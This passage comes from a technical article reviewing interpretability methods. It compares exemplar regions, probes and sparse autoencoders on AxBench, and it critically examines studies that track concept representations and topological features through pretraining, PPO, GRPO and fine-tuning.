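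How much information the regions seem to keep depends heavily on the comparison. A classifier that used only how often a text's tokens fell into one region was 64.1% accurate, compared with 65.2% for a classifier that used a single coordinate of the raw activations, a ratio of 98%. Both are weak, since guessing would give about 50% on balanced data. With all 203 regions, accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 95.9% for a full linear probe. Even with 20,295 regions, accuracy was only 90.5% of the full probe's. The regions therefore lose quite a lot of the information a probe can use, although an abstract for an earlier version of *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* cited a similar one-region figure, about 97%, as evidence that they largely preserve it.

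### The AxBench comparison

Exemplar regions do better at detecting concepts on AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and Arora (2025). Rumbelow used its 500 concepts for layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. Each concept has 144 training texts and 72 test texts, half of which contain the concept. She chose the region whose average direction best separated the training texts and scored each test text by its closest token. Some of the other methods in the table fit a new vector or classifier to the labelled texts, while others only select from an existing dictionary.

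| Method | Use of the labelled texts | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | Fits an intervention | 0.965 |
| Linear probe | Fits a classifier | 0.946 |
| Difference in means | Fits a direction | 0.946 |
| Exemplar regions (5,796) | Selects a region | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | Fits a classifier to word counts | 0.931 |
| Asking a language model | None | 0.921 |
| SAE, best feature | Selects a feature | 0.911 |
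| SAE, feature paired with the concept | None | 0.755 |
| PCA | Fits a direction to positives only | 0.712 |

Selecting the feature with labelled texts raised the SAE's score from 0.755 to 0.911, even though the benchmark's concepts come from written descriptions of this SAE's own features. Much of an SAE's weakness as a detector therefore comes from the difficulty of finding the right feature. The selection needs to be checked on held-out texts, because the best of 5,796 unrelated candidates would reach an AUROC of about 0.68 on the 144 training texts by luck.

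The lead of exemplar regions over the SAE is less secure than it looks in the table. In the earlier version, Rumbelow selected regions by the difference in average cosine between the two groups of texts. With the same number of regions, the regions' average directions scored 0.864 and the exemplars 0.881, both below the SAE. Under the new rule, the averages score 0.937 and the exemplars 0.832. Changing the selection rule raised the averages' score by 0.073, almost three times their 0.026 lead over the SAE. But the averages now beat the SAE at four of the five resolutions she tried, so the result doesn't depend on a single threshold.

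The bag-of-words score is a bigger concern, because it is within 0.006 of the exemplar regions' score even though the classifier doesn't use the network's activations. Most of these concepts must be recognizable from vocabulary, so a high score on AxBench is weak evidence about how a network represents meaning.

### Labels, data and output

For discovery, the better test is whether a method finds something nobody labelled. Rumbelow used 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. For each version, she built regions from 500 conversations and kept those that contained activations from the trained version but none from the original model. She then listed the vocabulary words closest to each region's average. In 17 of the 21 versions, at least one region had the secret word among its top four, and in 12 it came first. The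 vocabulary is too large for chance to explain these results. The method failed for "rock" and "salt".

SAEs have similar uses. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes describing texts by their SAE features when it would cost too much to have a language model label every text. The post *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* reports that such descriptions can group texts by style of reasoning, which embeddings based on meaning tend to miss.

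| Method | Labels | Data in the studies above | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | Positives only | 50 samples per concept | A few formulas | Position, width and lengths of a named concept |
| Linear probe | Positives and negatives | From a handful to about 1,000 examples | Two averages or a small classifier | Detector for a named concept |
| SAE | None, except to find a given concept | 500 million tokens | Long training run | Thousands of unnamed features |
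| Mixture of factor analyzers | None, except to find a given concept | 100 million activations | Long training run | Unnamed regions with local directions |
| Exemplar regions | None, except to find a given concept | About a thousandth of an SAE's tokens | One pass through the data | Unnamed regions, each with a real example |

A researcher could use a dictionary to find a candidate concept and then fit a capsule or a probe to describe it. The researcher should choose the positive samples by reading the texts or looking at the images, not by checking which ones activate the feature. Samples that activate a ReLU feature all lie in its half-space by construction, so a probe would separate them from the rest perfectly even if the feature meant nothing.

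## Tracking a concept's region during training

Fitting a capsule takes little computation, so researchers can refit it many times during training to track how a concept's region changes. Tang and colleagues fitted a new capsule to each concept at every checkpoint (a copy of the network saved at intervals during training) and compared it with the capsule from a reference checkpoint.

### Measures of drift

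If the reference capsule has axis a₀ and span s₀, and the capsule at checkpoint t has axis aₜ and span sₜ, the main measures are:

- **Axis rotation:** Δa = 1 − a₀·aₜ, the cosine distance between the two axes.
- **Span change:** Δs = sₜ − s₀, which is negative if the region narrows.
- **Norm-band change:** the changes in n_low, in n_high and in the width n_high − n_low.

The earlier samples (4, 3), (3, 4) and (6, 8) gave a capsule with axis (0.673, 0.740), a span of 0.018 and norms from 5 to 10. Suppose training moves (4, 3) to (0, 5) and leaves the other two unchanged. The axis becomes (0.419, 0.908), a rotation of 0.046. The span grows by 0.074, to 0.092, and the norm band stays the same. With 50 samples, moving one would barely rotate the axis, because the axis is an average, but it could change the span just as much.

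These measures also change for reasons unrelated to any particular concept. If training applied the same rotation to every activation vector in a layer, every axis would rotate, even though the distances between points would stay the same. Halving the length of every vector would halve the width of every norm band.

### Three training runs

Tang and colleagues tracked concepts through three training runs, each using a different method. Two of the methods were PPO and GRPO, forms of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

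| Training | Model | Concepts | Layers and checkpoints | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on captioned images | CLIP, from scratch | Image concepts | 5 layers, 6 checkpoints | Epoch 10 |
| PPO on visual questions | Qwen2-VL | Image concepts | 5 layers, 5 checkpoints | Original model |
| GRPO on 500 GSM8K problems | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18 math concepts | 5 layers, 4 checkpoints | Original model |

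The largest changes were in CLIP. In its last layer, the mean span fell from about 0.61 to 0.28, which narrows the cone from 67 to 44 degrees, but in layers 2 to 8 the spans grew. Axes rotated in all five layers. In the last one, the axes of the concepts that Tang and colleagues plot rotated by 0.65 to 0.87, or about 70 to 83 degrees. The norm bands narrowed and moved towards shorter lengths.

Sampling noise can't explain changes this large, but the concepts themselves may not have changed. Summed over the five layers, the rotation was about 2.9 for the 20 concepts that rotated most and about 2.4 for the 20 that rotated least. Such similar totals would be expected if the component shared by all activations had changed direction, because a capsule's axis can point largely along that component. If the shared component also grew in the last layer, every span there would shrink, regardless of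 what the samples had in common.

Fitting capsules to random labels at each checkpoint would test this explanation. If those capsules' spans also fell by about half, the narrowing would not be specific to concepts. Disentanglement scores for each checkpoint would also help, but Tang and colleagues report none for these runs.

They chose epoch 10 (the tenth pass through the training data) as the reference because they consider concept axes meaningless in a randomly initialized network. A random network would still be a useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on one, because many interpretability methods give plausible results even there. In its example, a probe predicted the sentiment of movie reviews from an untrained language model's activations with better than trivial accuracy.

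### Axis rotation and sampling noise

The changes during PPO were much smaller. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them. Spans hardly changed, and almost all the axis rotation was in the last layer, where it reached about 0.026, or 13 degrees. The norm band in that layer narrowed within the first 50 steps and then stayed about the same while the axes kept rotating. Only five layers were measured, so the rotation could have begun anywhere after the fourth measured layer.

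Tang and colleagues suggest judging axis rotation against the sampling noise described earlier, an average distance of 0.0141 between axes fitted to separate sets of 50 samples. This distance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples, so it falls to 0.0071 with 100. For Qwen2-VL's language model, it was 0.0176 with 25 samples and 0.0044 with 100, which implies about 0.009 with 50. The PPO rotation is about three times that estimate. But the noise figure is an average over three layers, and regions in the last layer are unusually wide, so the noise there is probably higher.

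Comparing axis rotation with sampling noise is appropriate only if each checkpoint gets a fresh set of samples. Tang and colleagues don't say whether they reused samples, but the GRPO results strongly suggest that they did. The mean axis rotation in that run stayed below 0.000007 in every layer, about 2,000 times smaller than the sampling noise. Fresh samples would almost certainly have produced a much larger rotation even if the model had not changed.

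Reusing the same samples throughout training removes most of the noise. Suppose one set of samples in the plane points at 0 and 20 degrees, and another at 10 and 30 degrees. The two sets' axes are 10 degrees apart, a cosine distance of 0.015. If training rotates everything by 2 degrees, each axis drifts by a cosine distance of 0.0006, which is 25 times smaller than the distance between the two axes.

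The PPO rotation is therefore very likely a real movement of the samples' average direction. Other samples of the same concept may not have moved in the same way. Tang and colleagues could test this by tracking two separate sets of samples and comparing their drifts.

As with CLIP, the movement may not be specific to concepts. All the plotted concepts, including vague ones such as "behind" and "ready", rotated by 0.018 to 0.033 in the last layer. A shift shared by all the vectors could produce this pattern. For example, adding (0, 2.3) to vectors near (10, 0) rotates their axis by 13 degrees, whatever they represent.

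### One concept's span after GRPO

The GRPO run rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for correct answers to math problems, with a bonus for the right format. Over 750 steps, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 0.512 to 0.536. This gain of 0.024 is small. If the test had 1,000 problems, the difference between two independent accuracies near 50% would have a standard error of about 0.022.

Most concept regions barely moved. In the last layer, the spans of 7 of the 18 concepts changed by more than 0.005. The span of "minute" changed by far the most, falling from 0.711 to 0.594, or from 73 to 66 degrees. Tang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training sharpens only a few concepts at particular layers.

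A single sample could have caused the whole change. If 49 samples lay within 0.594 of the axis and one lay at 0.711, moving that one inwards to 0.594 would reduce the span by 16% but the average distance by only 0.002. If the average of the unit vectors had length 0.5, moving the sample straight towards the axis would rotate the axis by at most about 0.1 degrees. This fits the report that the axis for "minute" stayed comparatively stable, but so would an even narrowing of the whole cloud. Comparing the span curves from before and after training would show which happened.

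The change for "minute" is also no larger than the drop in mean span in the earlier percentile test, which left out only the two or three farthest samples.

It is also the most striking result among 90 combinations of concept and layer. If the combinations were independent and each had a 5% chance of showing a notable change by luck, at least one would do so 99% of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after an example of this problem. In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people. When they did not correct for the number of comparisons, they found regions that seemed to respond to emotion.

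The span for "minute" changed much more than most of the others, so this isn't an ordinary fluctuation. But occasional large jumps are expected because a span depends on one sample. Neighbouring concepts give little evidence of a broader effect on time units. The spans for "month" and "year" also narrowed, but much less, and the span for "hour" stayed largely stable.

### Variation between training runs

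Even a change that affected every sample might not happen again if the same training were repeated, because runs can differ in their random starting values and in the order of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that, for fine-tuned models, this variation was roughly twice as large as the sampling variance that researchers usually report.

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated runs differ inside the network. For each model, they listed the 10,000 pairs of SAE features that were most strongly active together, pairing a feature from layer 14 of Qwen3-1.7B with one from layer 22. The distance between two models is the number of pairs on only one of their lists, divided by the number on either list.

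| Training | Distance from the original model | Distance between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 |
| GRPO | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

Supervised fine-tuning moved the model farther than the distance between separate supervised runs. GRPO did not move it farther than the distance between GRPO runs, although the model had learned its task. Chen and colleagues call this a failure to detect a change, not evidence that there was none. Their GRPO runs also varied in length, and one used a different reward, which may have increased the distances between them. Still, their result is a reason to doubt small changes seen in a single GRPO run, like the one for "minute".

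They also calculated how much evidence repeated runs can provide. Suppose training changes a model no more than rerunning the training does, so that the original model behaves like one more run. Then, with k runs, the chance that the original differs from all of them by more than any two runs differ from each other is at most 1/(k + 1). This comparison alone therefore can't give a p-value below 0.2 with four runs, and it needs 19 runs to reach 0.05.

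Tang and colleagues call their findings "empirical hypotheses suggested by the framework" and leave open whether the patterns hold for other models, datasets and random seeds. The contrast between broad changes in pretraining and local ones in reinforcement learning is especially uncertain because the runs differed in model, data, concepts and length, and at least one trained only small additions to the weights.

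Repeating each run with several seeds would be the most useful next step. Measuring the regions by percentile spans, or by average distance from the axis, would reduce the influence of single samples. Control concepts should include random labels and, for the math run, everyday words about as common in the problems as "minute". A run with random rewards would show how much the regions change when the model has nothing useful to learn.

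This would not show that a narrower region helps the model. If the change for "minute" matters, accuracy should improve more on problems about minutes than on similar problems about hours, and the improvement should be larger in runs where the span changes more.

### Following features and loops

Other methods can follow a network through training without labelled concepts. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder at each of many checkpoints, starting each autoencoder from the previous one's weights. The later autoencoders needed at most a twentieth as much training data as the first, and a feature could keep the same index in the dictionary from one checkpoint to the next. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) instead trains one dictionary on two or three checkpoints together.

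To measure how a feature forms, Xu and colleagues took the 25 or so tokens that activate it most in the final model. At each checkpoint, they computed the average cosine between pairs of these tokens' activations and subtracted the same average for random tokens. Features for single words scored high from the start, while features for broader concepts rose gradually. The method itself produces some of this rise, because Xu and colleagues chose the tokens by their activations at the end of training.

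The same measure would suit capsules well, because human labels avoid that selection problem. For m samples whose average unit vector has length ‖r̄‖, the average cosine over all pairs is

(m‖r̄‖² − 1)/(m − 1).

The capsule fit already computes r̄, an average that, unlike the span, uses every sample. Subtracting the value of r̄ for random samples corrects for a growing shared component. This correction would have mattered early in the training of one small GPT-2 model, when Xu and colleagues found that nearly all activations pointed in the same direction, so every concept would have had a very narrow capsule.

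They also found that feature directions kept drifting after the features' meanings had settled. A concept's axis can therefore rotate during pretraining while the concept's meaning stays the same.

Persistent homology connects all points closer together than some distance, then increases the distance and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and close up. The result depends only on the distances between points, so rotating a whole layer doesn't change it, but it also doesn't give a concept's location.

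In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) used this method to follow four language models during fine-tuning on helpful answers, harmless answers or both. They used the same prompts at every checkpoint and measured how much the loops changed between checkpoints. Most of the change came early. In 11 of 12 cases, it was more concentrated in the first third of training than in shuffled sequences of the same checkpoints. The early peak recurred with three seeds in each of the three models they retrained.

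Malhotra and colleagues also claim that the three kinds of training data leave distinguishable traces. When they repeated runs with different seeds, they found no detectable difference between the three during the early peak (p-values of 0.92 and above). They report differences at the end of training, but they did not repeat the full-length runs, so this claim has the same weakness as the GRPO result for "minute".

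Simpler measures, such as the movement of the cloud's centre, also showed the early peak, but they soon fell while the loops kept changing. Some of that change may be noise, since even a random Gaussian cloud of the same size produced about 238 loops.

The loops were only weakly linked to behaviour. They changed in all four models, but only the model already trained to follow instructions began refusing noticeably more harmful requests. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) reports a closer link in networks that first memorize their training examples and later learn to generalize. Lasting loops appeared in these networks' representations, and control experiments associated the loops with generalization rather than memorization.
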